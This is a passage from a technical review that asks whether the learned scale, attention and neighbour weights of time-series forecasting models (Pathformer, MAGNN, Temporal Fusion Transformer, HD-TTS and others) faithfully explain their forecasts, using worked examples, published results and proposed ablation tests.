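Here x summarises the input window, including its trend and periodic patterns, and W and V are learned matrices. The first term gives the ordinary scores. In the second, ε is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and softplus turns any number into a positive one. The model learns how much noise to add for each patch size.

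For example, suppose the router keeps two of four patch sizes, and the second- and third-ranked have scores of 0.8 and 0.5. Without noise, the router never selects the third for this window. If independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to each score, the third overtakes the second about 34% of the time, so its branch gets some training.

Adding this noise is a sensible way to train the model, but it affects what the weights can explain. A patch size may have a useful branch, and hence a high weight, partly because the noise selected it often enough early in training. The noise also forces the model to make reasonable forecasts with different combinations of patch sizes, which probably encourages the branches to become interchangeable. The more interchangeable they are, the less we can infer about the window from the patch sizes selected. The published formula doesn't switch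 the noise off after training, so an implementation that follows it literally could select different patch sizes for the same window on two runs.

There is some evidence that the router's choices matter. Chen and colleagues adapted a trained Pathformer to new data by retraining only some of its parameters, including the router's. This took about half as long as retraining the whole model and was nearly as accurate, so adjusting the weights over existing branches apparently helped a good deal. But this result concerns average accuracy on a new dataset, and two patch sizes could still be interchangeable for any given window.

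## What a shift of weights with the horizon shows

Several multi-scale forecasters put more weight on the fine scale for the next few steps and more on the coarse scale for distant ones. Training can produce this shift even on data with no slow dynamics, so the shift alone doesn't show that a model relies on slow dynamics when it forecasts far ahead. People usually interpret it that way, and they may be right about a particular model. Some published examples are also harder to interpret because they compare weights from separately trained models.

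### Why distant steps favour coarse scales

Suppose hourly particle readings vary around a constant mean of 40. Each hour keeps 0.9 of the previous hour's deviation from that mean and adds some unpredictable noise. The best forecast for h hours ahead is then

forecast = 0.9^h × latest reading + (1 − 0.9^h) × mean

The latest observation keeps 90% of its influence one step ahead, but only about 8% at 24 steps. If the latest reading is 60, the forecasts are as follows:

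| Hours ahead | Weight of latest reading | Weight of mean | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 58.0 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 50.6 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 45.6 |
| 24 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 41.6 |

A forecaster with two scales could come close to this if its fine branch returned the latest reading and its coarse branch returned the average of a long window. Its coarse weight would climb from 0.10 to 0.92 as the horizon grew. The process has a fixed mean, and deviations from it halve about every seven hours, so recent readings become less useful and the mean is left as the best guess. A reader might mistake the climb for evidence that slow dynamics had taken over, although this process has no slow dynamics.

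The weights matter to this forecast, since using the latest reading as the forecast for step 24 would raise the expected squared error by about 85%. The shift can therefore be real and useful to the model even if the usual explanation of it is wrong.

If we measure contributions relative to the window mean, the coarse branch contributes nothing at any step, even where its weight is 0.92, because the weight multiplies a deviation of zero. The fine branch supplies the whole predicted deviation, which is 18 units at the first step and 1.6 at the last.

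A real slow process in the data, such as the drift of the heating season, would also move weight to the coarse scale. The weights could look much the same without such a process, but the coarse branch's readout would then stay near a constant instead of following the drift.

### A pattern that everyone expects

In *Multi-Scale Adaptive Graph Neural Network for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2022) said they designed their model, MAGNN, partly because they expected this shift. They argued that large scales are "more important for long-term forecasting" and small scales for short-term forecasting, so a model should not treat all scales equally. They later plotted the learned weights for two datasets and reported the same pattern.

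In *EnergyPatchTST*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) forecast wind power from hourly values, daily means and weekly means. They report that the hourly values matter most for 96-hour forecasts, and the daily and weekly means for 720-hour forecasts. They write that this analysis "confirms our intuition".

A pattern everyone expects is plausible, but that makes it weak evidence of faithfulness. A plot supports an interpretation only to the extent that it would have looked different if the interpretation were false. In the example above, the weights shift as expected even though there are no slow dynamics to explain the shift.

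EnergyPatchTST has no scale weights in the usual sense, because it joins the representations of all scales into one long vector and passes it to a small network. Li and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the importance of each scale. They attribute the shift to seasonal and cyclical behaviour, which they expect to be more visible over longer horizons. But the look-back window is 336 hours, so the weekly scale consists of just two averages, which can show whether last week was windier than the week before but contain very little information about seasons.

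Their ablations are a more direct check. The table shows how much the mean squared error increases when each component is removed, calculated from the published errors.

| Removed component | 96-hour forecasts | 720-hour forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-scale processing | 9% | 9% |
| Known future variables, such as weather | 4% | 6% |
| Pre-training on other datasets | 2% | 5% |

If the coarse scales became dominant at long horizons, removing them should hurt the forecasts more there, but it hurt them about equally at both horizons. Removing either of the other two components did hurt more at the long horizon, so the comparison can detect an effect of horizon. The result doesn't support the claimed shift, but it doesn't disprove it either, because a model without coarse scales may learn to extract slow patterns from the hourly values.

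### Steps within one model and models for different horizons

"Weights by horizon" can refer to two different comparisons. A *within-model* comparison is between the sets of weights that one trained model computes for each future step, as HD-TTS does in the plots by Marisca and colleagues. In a *between-model* comparison, researchers train a separate model for each horizon and compare the models' weights.

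MAGNN's plots compare separately trained models, each of which forecasts a single value 3, 6, 12 or 24 steps ahead. Each model starts with 168 past steps and halves the sequence length three times, which gives four scales. The coarsest scales in the 3-step and 24-step models come from different networks and may contain different information. One model might also combine small weights with vectors of large magnitude while another does the opposite. A higher weight on a coarse scale at 24 steps could therefore reflect the horizon, the magnitude of the vectors or just the random starting point of training.

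MAGNN's weights also come from a sigmoid function, which turns each score into a number between zero and one independently of the others. The four weights needn't add up to one, so they aren't shares of a total. All variables have the same four weights for a given window, even in the road-traffic dataset with 862 sensors.

The same number of steps also covers different lengths of time in the two plotted datasets, so "long-term forecasting" means something different in each plot. For hourly traffic data, 24 steps is a day, but for solar power, with a reading every ten minutes, it is four hours. The whole look-back window for solar power covers 28 hours.

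On the solar data, the weights may shift because recent readings become less informative at longer horizons. MAGNN's relative error there rose steadily from 0.177 at 3 steps to 0.411 at 24. This explanation fits the traffic data less well. A traffic forecast 24 hours ahead is for the same time of day as the latest reading, so that reading may be more useful than it is for forecasts 6 or 12 hours ahead. MAGNN's traffic error was highest at 6 steps (0.456) and slightly lower at 12 and 24 (0.442 and 0.443). The same shift in weights may therefore have different causes in the two datasets.

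A plot of the weights for the exchange-rate dataset would have been a useful control, because Chen and colleagues found hardly any multi-scale patterns in it. If the weights shifted with the horizon there too, repeating slow patterns would be an unlikely explanation.

A model that forecasts a whole span of 720 steps must also forecast the first 96, so a single set of weights is a compromise between near and distant steps. MSMIXER works this way, and its weight α, which balances the scale branches against the linear path, stayed at about 0.5 when Cherif trained it separately for spans from 96 to 720 steps on ETTh1.

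Accuracy changed much more. MSMIXER had a slightly lower error than a plain linear model at 96 steps, but a 6% higher error at 720 steps (0.654 against 0.616). Cherif suggests that the linear path becomes the dominant predictive component at longer horizons on hourly data, but α does not reflect such a shift.

Comparing weights within one model avoids many of these problems because all the weights come from the same training run. But the quantities the weights multiply can still vary. In the model by Zou and colleagues, each scale makes its own forecast for every future step, so the weights for steps 1 and 24 multiply different numbers. Contributions can also shift along the horizon while the weights stay fixed, as they did in M2Patch.

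### When the fine scale becomes useless

Softmax weights are relative, so the coarse weight can rise even when the coarse score doesn't change. For example, if the coarse score stays at 1 while the fine score falls from 2 for a near step to −1 for a distant one, the coarse weight rises from 0.27 to 0.88.

We can't tell from the raw scores whether the coarse scale became more useful or the fine scale less useful. Adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so only the differences between scores affect the forecast. A fall of three in the fine score has the same effect as a rise of three in the coarse score.

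The forecast errors of the individual scales are more informative. If two forecasts are unbiased and their errors are uncorrelated, the best weighted average gives each a weight inversely proportional to the variance of its errors. The coarse weight then behaves as follows:

| Forecast step | Fine error variance | Coarse error variance | Best coarse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
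| Distant, coarse forecast equally good | 16 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Distant, coarse forecast worse | 32 | 8 | 0.80 |

In the last row, the coarse weight has quadrupled even though the coarse forecast's error variance has doubled. The errors of real scales are usually correlated because the scales share information, which makes the formula more complicated. But the weights still depend on how good each scale is relative to the others.

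Zou and colleagues intend their model to give the most weight to the most reliable scale at each step, and they expect fine scales to become less reliable as the horizon grows. Their training penalises each scale's errors separately, so every scale produces a usable forecast, and an analyst could measure how quickly each one deteriorates. In their published discussion of the weights, they instead compare a volatile variable with a periodic one, and conclude that the model gives more weight to the fine scale for the volatile variable and to the coarse scale for the periodic one.

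They also compared three ways of combining the scales. These are the mean squared errors, averaged over four horizons:

| Dataset | Equal weights | Learned scale weights | Adaptive weights for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.431 | 0.422 | 0.418 |
| ETTm1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.373 |
| Exchange rates | 0.380 | 0.359 | 0.340 |

The adaptive weights lowered the error by 1% or less on the two electricity-transformer datasets and by 5% on exchange rates, compared with learned weights that don't adapt to the step. The largest gain came from the dataset in which MAGNN's designers found hardly any multi-scale patterns. This fits the idea that recent details lose their value at least as well as it fits the idea that the model uses slow cycles. However, exchange rates can drift slowly without repeating. The adaptive weights also vary between windows, so the horizon may not account for the whole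 gain.

### Attention by forecast step in the Temporal Fusion Transformer

*Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* gives an influential example of reading weights by forecast step. Its model assigns attention weights to individual time steps, not to scales, and each forecast step has its own weights over the same set of value vectors. The weights cover the look-back window and the future steps up to the one being forecast. For those future steps, the model knows inputs such as the date and holidays.

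The designers averaged these weights over many forecasts to find lasting patterns. For electricity and traffic, they found peaks at daily intervals. Retail sales had a weaker weekly pattern, with the most weight on the last few days. For stock-market volatility, the average weights were about equal at all positions, which the designers compared to a moving average that could extract a trend from noisy data. But softmax also returns equal weights when the scores don't distinguish between positions, so a flat average needn't mean the model has found a trend.

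Part of any change in attention weights with the horizon follows from the model's design. A mask stops each step from attending to later ones, so more distant steps can attend to more future positions. The retail model uses a window of 90 past days and forecasts 30 days ahead. If it spread its attention equally over all available positions, the share on the past would fall from 99% for the first forecast day to 75% for the last.

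The attention weights cover only part of the computation. Recurrent layers process the sequence before attention does, so the vector for one hour can include information from earlier hours. Gated connections also carry information around the attention layer, and the weights don't show how much that information contributes to the forecast.

The designers tested the attention layer by replacing its computed weights with a learned matrix that was the same for every window. This was one of the two most damaging changes to the model's temporal components, which raised the loss for 90th-percentile forecasts by more than 6% on average. Attention that adapts to each window is therefore useful. But the fixed matrix still has a separate row for each forecast step, so the experiment doesn't test whether the weights need to change with the horizon. The averaged plots leave out most of the variation between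 windows that the experiment shows to be useful.

Later work has raised doubts about the weights the same model uses to select input variables. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) tested these weights in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, using synthetic electricity data for which they could calculate the true importance of each input. The Temporal Fusion Transformer forecast the data as accurately as the best competing model, but its variable weights didn't resemble the true importances. It also gave some weight to two inputs that were pure noise.

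Softmax can't give an input zero weight, so a little weight on noise is unavoidable, but that doesn't explain the wider mismatch. The true importances describe the data, and an accurate model could rely on a different mix of overlapping inputs. Hertel and colleagues were also presenting a competing method. Their result is a good reason to doubt that the variable weights describe the data, but they didn't test the attention over time steps.

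In their experiments on German electricity demand, the mask kept the model's forecasts for the first few days from using the holiday markers for later days, which caused large errors just before Christmas. We therefore can't judge the relevance of those markers from the lack of attention to them.

Researchers still read the variable weights as importance. *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* (2025) compares the weights on rainfall data from different sources and infers that Daymet may be reliable and NLDAS may not. Two records of the same rainfall probably overlap largely, so a model could give more weight to either one without much effect on its forecasts.

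### Peak hours in Panama

*When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak* (Akamatsu and Yamanaka, 2026) tests whether the future hour with the most attention explains when the forecast peaks. The model forecasts electricity demand in Panama for the next 24 hours. It converts the past 168 hours of demand into an image, which a vision transformer summarises in a vector. This vector attends to 24 vectors, one for each future hour, which each contain 12 weather values and three calendar variables but no demand data.

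For each of 31 daily windows in January 2019, the researchers averaged the attention weights over the model's eight heads and compared the hour that had the largest weight to the hour of peak demand.

| Source of the predicted peak hour | Median error | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast | 0 hours | 51.6% |
| Same day of the previous week | 0 hours | 51.6% |
| Largest attention weight | 5 hours | 0% |

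The forecast peak was closer to the observed peak in 27 windows, the attention peak was closer in two, and they tied in the other two. Using the attention plot to explain the peak's timing would therefore usually have been misleading.

When attention is spread widely, a tiny difference can decide which hour has the largest weight. Akamatsu and Yamanaka therefore also measured the total attention within one hour of each peak. Equal weights would give this three-hour period 12.5% of the attention. The period around the observed peak received 1.16 times that, or only 14.5%, and the period around the forecast peak received 1.11 times. The figure for the previous week's peak hour was 1.14, so the extra attention wasn't specific to the actual peak.

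However, the attention profiles of individual windows had an average correlation of 0.83 with the mean profile, so the weights weren't random. When the researchers replaced the future weather values with their averages from the training data, without retraining the model, the profile became almost flat and the concentration around the observed peak fell from 1.16 to 1.00.

This shows that the pattern didn't come from the position of the hours alone. But the flatness is not very surprising, because with constant weather the vectors for the 24 hours differ only in their calendar variables, which describe holidays and school days and normally stay the same all day. Nearly identical vectors get nearly equal attention. The experiment shows what influences the weights but, as Akamatsu and Yamanaka point out, not what the attention does for the forecast.

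They repeated the peak comparison with three training runs that differed only in their random seeds, using 30 windows available for all three.

| Seed | Median forecast error | Median attention error | Forecast closer | Attention closer | Correlation with mean profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 hours | 4.5 hours | 26 | 2 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0 hours | 6 hours | 25 | 2 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0 hours | 1 hour | 22 | 2 | 0.89 |

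The forecast was a better guide to the peak than attention in every run, but the gap varied considerably. The concentration of attention around the observed peak also varied, from 1.12 to 1.56.

The study covers one dataset and one month, and neighbouring windows share most of their history. Attention might also not match the peak in this model, because weather can affect demand after a delay and the model uses one set of attention weights for all 24 forecast values. The model can also learn the usual peak hour from past demand, without using the weather.

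This evidence applies to scale weights only by analogy, because the model has none and its attention doesn't change from one forecast step to the next. But the study does show that weights can form a stable pattern and respond to the inputs without supporting a reader's explanation of them. The differences between seeds also matter for horizon plots. Someone who had trained only the third model would have found that attention typically peaked within an hour of the demand peak, and might reasonably have taken that as confirmation.

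## What missing data and neighbour weights show about reliance on other sensors

A forecasting model's weights can also shift when a sensor fails. Plots of HD-TTS's weights show that when a sensor has no recent readings, the model puts more weight on the higher spatial levels, which pool several sensors. Marisca and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves the missing information from the sensor's neighbours. This is probably true for their synthetic data, but a model could shift its weights in the same way without getting anything useful from the neighbours.

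### Three causes of the same shift

When a reading is missing, HD-TTS receives a zero in the mask and a repeat of the last value. Both enter the input encoder, so either can change the representations and, through them, the weights.

Suppose an air-quality sensor has sent nothing for ten hours, and the weight on the levels that involve neighbours has risen. This may be *rerouting*, where the model learned during training to rely on the pooled representations for failed sensors because they gave better forecasts, so its forecast now depends on what the neighbours measured. Or the model may only be reacting to the missing flag. The zeros change the sensor's own representations in a way that lowers their scores, and softmax shifts the weight to the other representations, whether or not they are useful. A third possibility is that the model is reacting to the flat line, because ten identical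 readings look like very still air. In that case, the weight might shift in the same way for a working sensor on a calm night.

These causes can occur together. A model that relies on neighbouring sensors when data is missing has to detect the gap somehow, so a reaction to the missing-data flag doesn't refute the usual interpretation. A shift of weight to the neighbours would refute it if their readings still made no difference to the forecast. An analyst therefore needs one test for what triggers the shift and another for what the forecast depends on.

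### Varying the values and the flag separately

In a real gap, the repeated value and the missing-data flag always occur together. To separate their effects, the analyst takes windows in which the sensor worked and runs each through the trained model four times, once for each combination of readings and mask. The last ten hours contain either the true readings or one repeated value, and the mask marks those hours as either present or missing. The table shows the total weight that three imaginary models place on representations that involve neighbours.

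| Last ten hours | Mask | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | Present | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Repeated value | Present | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| True readings | Missing | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Repeated value | Missing | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

In an ordinary gap, the weight on neighbouring sensors rises from 0.30 to 0.58 in all three models, so plots of real gaps would look the same. In Model A, the rise comes mainly from the missing-data flag, which adds 0.22 with true readings and 0.24 with a repeated value. Weight therefore shifts away from the sensor's own history even when that history is intact. In Model B, the rise comes mainly from the repeated value. The weight would also shift if a stuck sensor kept sending the same number without reporting a fault, so it would be wrong to attribute that shift to missing data.

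In Model C, the flag and the repeated value each have little effect unless both are present. Averaging over the rows hides this, because it shows the flag adding 0.15 and the repeated value adding 0.13. Reporting all four cells is therefore better than reporting two average effects.

The model's reaction in the third row may be arbitrary, because true readings marked as missing never occur in training, where the fill step always overwrites them. Flat readings marked as present, as in the second row, occur in real data, so the analyst can compare that row with windows in which a working sensor reported nearly constant values.

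Not every model receives both signs. *ST-GRAT* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2020) forecasts road speeds from past speeds and the time, without a mask, and replaces missing speeds with zeros. A broken detector therefore gives the model the same input as stationary traffic. If the model's attention moves to other roads during a gap, it may be reacting to an apparent traffic jam.

### Scrambling the neighbours' data

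To find out whether the forecast depends on the neighbours, the analyst takes windows in which the sensor has failed and replaces the neighbours' readings with readings from another week, at the same hour and on the same weekday. The failed sensor's input and all the masks stay as they were. Matching the hour preserves the usual daily cycle, so any damage comes from losing what the neighbours measured on that particular day. The same replacement in windows where the sensor works provides a comparison. These errors are again illustrative:

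| Model | Target sensor | Error with true neighbour data | Error with scrambled neighbour data |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Working | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| D | Failed | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| E | Working | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| E | Failed | 7.5 | 7.7 |

In model D, scrambling the neighbours' readings raises the error by 2.5 units when the sensor has failed and by 0.3 when it works, as expected if the model switches to its neighbours when the sensor fails. Model E might shift just as much weight to the neighbours, but its forecasts hardly use their current readings. Its pooled representations may contribute little more than a typical daily profile, which the model can construct from the clock features.

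Model D's result doesn't prove that the shift matters, since the levels involving neighbours already had 0.30 of the weight before the gap. To test this, the analyst can keep the gap but reset the weights to their values for the intact window. If the forecast barely changes, the neighbours' readings were reaching it without the shift.

Looking at the forecasts as well as the errors is useful because scrambling could change the forecasts a good deal without making them worse on average. The model would then be relying on neighbouring sensors without becoming more accurate.

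In the control experiment for HD-TTS, all sensors had the same signal. A scrambling test there would probably show that the model depends strongly on neighbouring sensors, but it wouldn't show how much the model depends on neighbours with different signals.

### Gaps that carry information

So far, the flag has only marked that a reading is missing, but sometimes the gap itself is a clue to the missing value. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GeoMAE*, point out that extreme weather can knock out sensors. They also find that the share of missing air-quality data in Beijing was notably lower in 2016 than in other years, which they attribute to maintenance budgets.

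Suppose storms occupy 10% of all hours, and a sensor fails in 30% of stormy hours but only 5% of the others. When a reading is missing, the chance of a storm is

0.10 × 0.30 / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.40

If particle levels average 15 in storms and 40 otherwise, the best estimate without any readings is 37.5. Knowing that the sensor has failed lowers that estimate to 30. A model would therefore be right to lower its forecast because of the flag, even though it has learned nothing from the neighbours.

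The solar-power data that Marisca and colleagues used contain an extreme case. They mark the zeros that solar farms report at night as missing, so a long gap usually means that it is dark. The neighbouring farms are dark too, and a shift of weight towards them at night could not retrieve any current readings. (The clock features also tell the model when it is night, so the flag adds little here.)

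In GraphMSO, by contrast, the team created the gaps at random, so a missing-data flag carries no information about the signal. Even a well-tested explanation of the weights on those data may therefore not apply to a real network, where the flag may also indicate the weather.

### Gap patterns the model has not seen

How a model learns to weight its representations depends on the gaps in its training data. Marisca and colleagues simulate spatiotemporal block faults in which each fault spreads from one sensor to all its direct neighbours. In these data, a sensor fails alone only in scattered single gaps, never for hours at a time. A model trained on them may learn that a long gap at one sensor makes the nearest sensors useless too, and then ignore a working neighbour when only one sensor fails.

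Ke and colleagues tested how accuracy changes when a model meets a different amount of missing data than it was trained on. They used hourly data from 35 monitoring stations in Beijing and varied the share of missing inputs separately for training and testing. A recurrent network had a mean absolute error of about 25 to 27 when the shares matched, and a noticeably higher error when they didn't. A simple feed-forward network was less accurate at its best, but its error stayed between 27 and 29 in most combinations. Training on a mixture of shares made the models more stable but slightly reduced their peak accuracy.

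They attribute this to changes in the inputs. If a model fills gaps with zeros, more gaps mean more zeros, and the average of the mask also changes. Their own model fills gaps with small random numbers and rescales the mask to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

This rescaling can make the weights harder to interpret. If we apply the published formula to a whole window, the flag for a missing reading becomes −3 when 10% of the data are missing, −1 when half are, and −0.33 when 90% are. A sensor's flag would then change when other sensors fail, and its weights could react even if no information passes between sensors. Ke and colleagues measured errors, not attention weights, so we don't yet know how much the weights react in practice. A cautious analyst would run the two-by-two and scrambling tests separately for each common gap pattern.

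### Why a group's weight names no neighbour

Even if a forecast depends on the neighbours, a weight on one of HD-TTS's higher spatial levels doesn't show which neighbour matters. Suppose sensors stand in a line, the model pools them in threes, and messages travel one link at a time. Sensors 4, 5 and 6 form a group. Before pooling, each receives messages from the sensors beside it, so the group's vector contains information from sensors 3 to 7. The model then copies this vector back to the members and mixes the copies along the links. Sensor 5 gets copies only from its own group, but sensor 6 also gets one from the group of sensors 7, 8 and 9. Sensor 6's representation at this level therefore contains information from eight sensors, 3 to 10.

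The "neighbour" levels for a sensor include its own history, so some of the weight on those levels indirectly multiplies the sensor's own data. If sensor 5 fails and causes sensors 4 and 6 to fail too, three of the five sensors used to compute sensor 5's group representation have no recent readings. A large weight on that representation may then mostly multiply old values.

Scrambling one sensor's readings at a time would show which sensors the model relies on. The analyst should also scramble sensors with similar readings together, because the model may be able to use one in place of another.

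Other models assign a weight to each neighbour. *Beyond Attention* (Alisetti, Kalagi and Krishnagopal, 2025) takes these weights from a learned table with one score for every pair of road sensors. Alisetti and colleagues say the table gives insight into which relationships most influence the forecast. But the table is the same at every time step, so a failed neighbour keeps its full weight. The scores are also symmetric, so the score from A to B equals the score from B to A. Normalising each row can make the two weights differ, but the difference depends on the other scores in the two rows, not on the direction of traffic.

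### Attention with nowhere else to go

Softmax weights neighbours only relative to one another, so the weights can't show that none of them is useful. If three neighbours all score 5, each gets a weight of one third, and the same happens if they all score −5. Park and colleagues observe that a sensor must therefore attend to others even when there is no spatial correlation.

Their solution is a *sentinel*, an extra option computed from the sensor's own state. With e(j) as the score of sensor j and e(s) as the score of the sentinel, the weights are

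α(j) = exp(e(j)) / (exp(e(s)) + Σ exp(e(k)))

and the sentinel gets whatever is left over. (The published formula has e(s) instead of exp(e(s)), presumably by mistake, since a negative score would make the other weights add up to more than one.) If the three neighbours have scores of −5 and the sentinel has a score of 0, the sentinel gets 0.98 and each neighbour less than 0.01.

On speed data from 207 sensors in Los Angeles, removing the sentinel raised the mean absolute error from 2.80 to 2.89, or about 3%. Halving the size of the model's vectors had the same effect. So the sentinel seems to help the model, but this comparison doesn't show what a particular sentinel weight means.

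In one case that Park and colleagues interpret in detail, a road became congested at about 16:50 and cleared at about 19:35. During the congestion, the model gave a lot of attention to a sensor 0.9 miles away where the speed had changed about 30 minutes earlier. As the road cleared, two of the attention heads shifted weight to the sentinel, which they take to mean that the model was using features it had already extracted. This is plausible, but they don't scramble the other roads' data to check it. The weight that doesn't go to the sentinel isn't all on neighbours either, because the model can also attend to the sensor itself.

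Including the sensor itself isn't always enough to let a model ignore its neighbours, as Mustafa and Burkholz (2024), in *GATE*, show for standard graph attention networks. In the version they analyse most closely, the score that node i gives to node j is a · φ(Wh(i) + Wh(j)), where h is a node's vector, W and a are learned, and φ leaves positive numbers unchanged. With a single positive feature x = Wh, the score of the neighbour minus the node's score for itself is

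at node i: a(x(i) + x(j)) − 2a·x(i) = a(x(j) − x(i))

at node j: a(x(i) + x(j)) − 2a·x(j) = a(x(i) − x(j))

Lowering the neighbour's weight at one end of the link raises it at the other. If a = 1, x(i) = 3 and x(j) = 1, node i gives its neighbour 0.14 times the weight it gives itself, but node j gives its neighbour 7.4 times as much as itself. With several features, a network can suppress both directions, but only with large attention parameters, which training does not easily produce.

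Mustafa and Burkholz solve this by using separate attention parameters for the node and for its neighbours. In the example, parameters of 1 and −1 reduce the neighbour's relative weight to below 0.003 at both ends.

They also built classification tasks in which each node's own features contained the answer. Standard networks still used information from the neighbours, although some eventually classified every test node correctly. A model can therefore keep attending to neighbours even when they add no useful information for the task.

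This result doesn't apply directly to HD-TTS, because its options include the sensor's own history and its scores work differently. But its weights still add up to one, so some representation will get the largest weight even in a regional blackout that leaves only old readings everywhere.

### A gate tested on English roads

In *Explaining spatial information flow in short-term traffic forecasting models*, Li, Chen and Jin (2026) built a forecasting model that measures how much each sensor takes from its neighbours, and checked that measure in two ways. They used a year of data from 498 sensors on England's main roads. The model uses six hours of history, in 30-minute steps, to forecast traffic volume and speed for the next step. It has one graph attention layer in the encoder, which processes the history, and another in the decoder, which produces the forecast.

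In each of these layers, a gate ρ between zero and one combines the sensor's own state h with the average state of its neighbours, n:

new state = (1 − ρ) × h + ρ × n

The model computes ρ from h and n for every sensor and time step. A small gate means a small contribution at this point, because the states come from a recurrent unit whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, and the attention only averages them. The vectors therefore can't grow without limit to offset a small gate, as they can with many scale weights.

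#### Comparison with measured traffic

Li and colleagues first compared the encoder gate with the measured traffic flow at four times of day on a Monday and a Sunday. Sensors with more traffic tended to have higher gate values every time, with rank correlations between 0.46 and 0.86. As a control, they also compared the gate with distance from London and found no correlation stronger than 0.19. They consider this consistent with busy roads being more closely linked to the roads around them.

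They also acknowledge that the gate could rise with traffic volume for reasons unrelated to the neighbours, because the model computes the gate from the sensor's own state, which contains its recent volume.

The pattern over time is less clear than the pattern across sensors. The average gate rose around the Monday rush hours, but it was slightly higher in the window before 03:44 (0.385) than in the one before 15:44 (0.378), when traffic is much heavier. It was 0.376 at 03:14, the last step of one window, and 0.428 half an hour later, the first step of another. Traffic is unlikely to change much at that hour, so the gate probably also depends on a step's position in the window.

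#### Closing the gates

Li and colleagues then trained the model with a penalty on the average gate, at 16 strengths from zero to 10,000. The penalty pushes the model to use its neighbours less, unless doing so would reduce accuracy too much.

| Penalty | Encoder gate | Decoder gate | Volume error (vehicles per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.386 | 0.325 | 124.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.089 | 118.1 |
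| 1 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 118.3 |

Without the penalty, the model took almost 40% of each encoder state from the neighbours, yet a model that took less than 1% made slightly better forecasts of volume. Its error for speed was slightly higher, at 1.569 miles per hour rather than 1.550. A large gate value is therefore not evidence that good forecasts of volume require the neighbours. The unpenalised model might still do badly without the neighbours, because it learned to use them. Scrambling their data in that model would settle this, but the study doesn't include that test.

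The encoder gate closed first. The encoder has twelve gate values per sensor for every one in the decoder, so most of the penalty applies to it, and closing its gate reduces the penalty more. Li and colleagues conclude that the order reflects this difference rather than how much each layer matters.

At very high penalties, the volume error rose to 145.5. The paper attributes the rise to the loss of information the model needs, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained with no graph layers had an error of only 127.8. The strongest penalties probably also disrupted training.

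#### Removing the layers

The 127.8 comes from a second set of experiments, in which Li and colleagues removed one or both graph layers and retrained the model. They repeated this for four interval lengths, and with a clipped gate that can reach exactly zero. These are the volume errors, with no penalty on the gates:

| Graph layers kept | Gate | 15 min | 30 min | 60 min | 180 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
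| Both | Standard | 113.1 | 124.3 | 141.7 | 161.0 |
| Decoder only | Standard | 118.3 | 118.3 | 136.1 | 159.6 |
| Encoder only | Standard | 110.3 | 117.8 | 131.8 | not run |
| Both | Clipped | 111.0 | 116.0 | 148.0 | 159.6 |
| Decoder only | Clipped | 113.1 | 119.9 | 152.7 | 162.9 |
| Encoder only | Clipped | 113.4 | 120.5 | 133.4 | 163.2 |
| Neither | – | 117.5 | 127.8 | 137.4 | 169.8 |

At 30 minutes with the standard gate, removing either layer alone improved the model's accuracy, but removing both reduced it. Li and colleagues conclude that the two layers are largely redundant and that one opportunity to exchange information is enough. At 15 minutes, however, removing the encoder layer raised the error from 113.1 to 118.3, which contradicts the claim in their abstract that removing either layer alone leaves accuracy at least as good. With the clipped gate, keeping both layers was best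 at three of the four intervals.

The error is 118.3 vehicles per hour with both gates closed and 127.8 with both graph layers removed, although neither model gets much from neighbouring sensors when it forecasts. Li and colleagues suggest that the layers shaped the rest of the network early in training, before the gates closed. If so, a closed gate correctly shows that the trained model makes little use of neighbouring sensors, but a new model trained without the layers might still do worse.

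The difference may also be partly due to chance in training. Li and colleagues trained each version once, from a single random seed, and stopped after a fixed number of updates, while the validation error was still fluctuating. They regard differences below about 4 vehicles per hour as uninterpretable. The model without graph layers finished with a validation error of 134.4, well above its best of 125.8. The model with a penalty of 0.1 finished at 122.8, with a best of 120.6. The gap between the two models is therefore 11.6 at the end of training but only 5.2 between their best values.

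The best values also change the result for removing a single layer. At 30 minutes with the standard gate, the best value is 119.7 with both layers, 121.8 without the encoder layer and 123.2 without the decoder layer, so keeping both looks best. It would take several runs with different seeds to tell whether either layer can be dropped.

About a tenth of the readings in this dataset are missing, and the model receives a flag for each. Li and colleagues could have used these flags to check whether the gate opens when a sensor fails, but they don't report doing so. Their study is still unusually thorough, because it compares an internal measure of reliance with both outside measurements and the effect of removing the parts of the model that the measure describes.

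### Reading neighbour attention as causation

Some researchers go further and read attention between sensors as a sign of cause and effect. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network: Explaining Causalities with Attention*, Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) detect attacks on a small working water-treatment plant. Their model learns how 51 sensors and actuators normally behave and raises an alarm when its errors jump. It then maps the strongest attention weights to and from the affected components to show how the disturbance may have spread.

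Koistinen and colleagues compared these maps with documents about the plant. They judged the causal relationships correct or partially correct for 12 of 20 alarms based on sensor data, and for 14 of 22 based on network traffic. "Partially correct" can mean that the map links the right components in the wrong direction, or that the correct link is much weaker than unrelated ones. This is a generous standard, because direction is central to a causal claim. It would help to know how often a random map would meet it.

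The comparison is also partly circular. Without prior knowledge of the plant, the model often linked pumps or valves that behaved alike but had no causal connection. Koistinen and colleagues removed many of these links by adding a graph of the plant's structure to the attention scores, so some agreement with that structure is built in. They acknowledge the problem of non-causal correlations and present the graph as a trade-off, because it can also filter out meaningful links.

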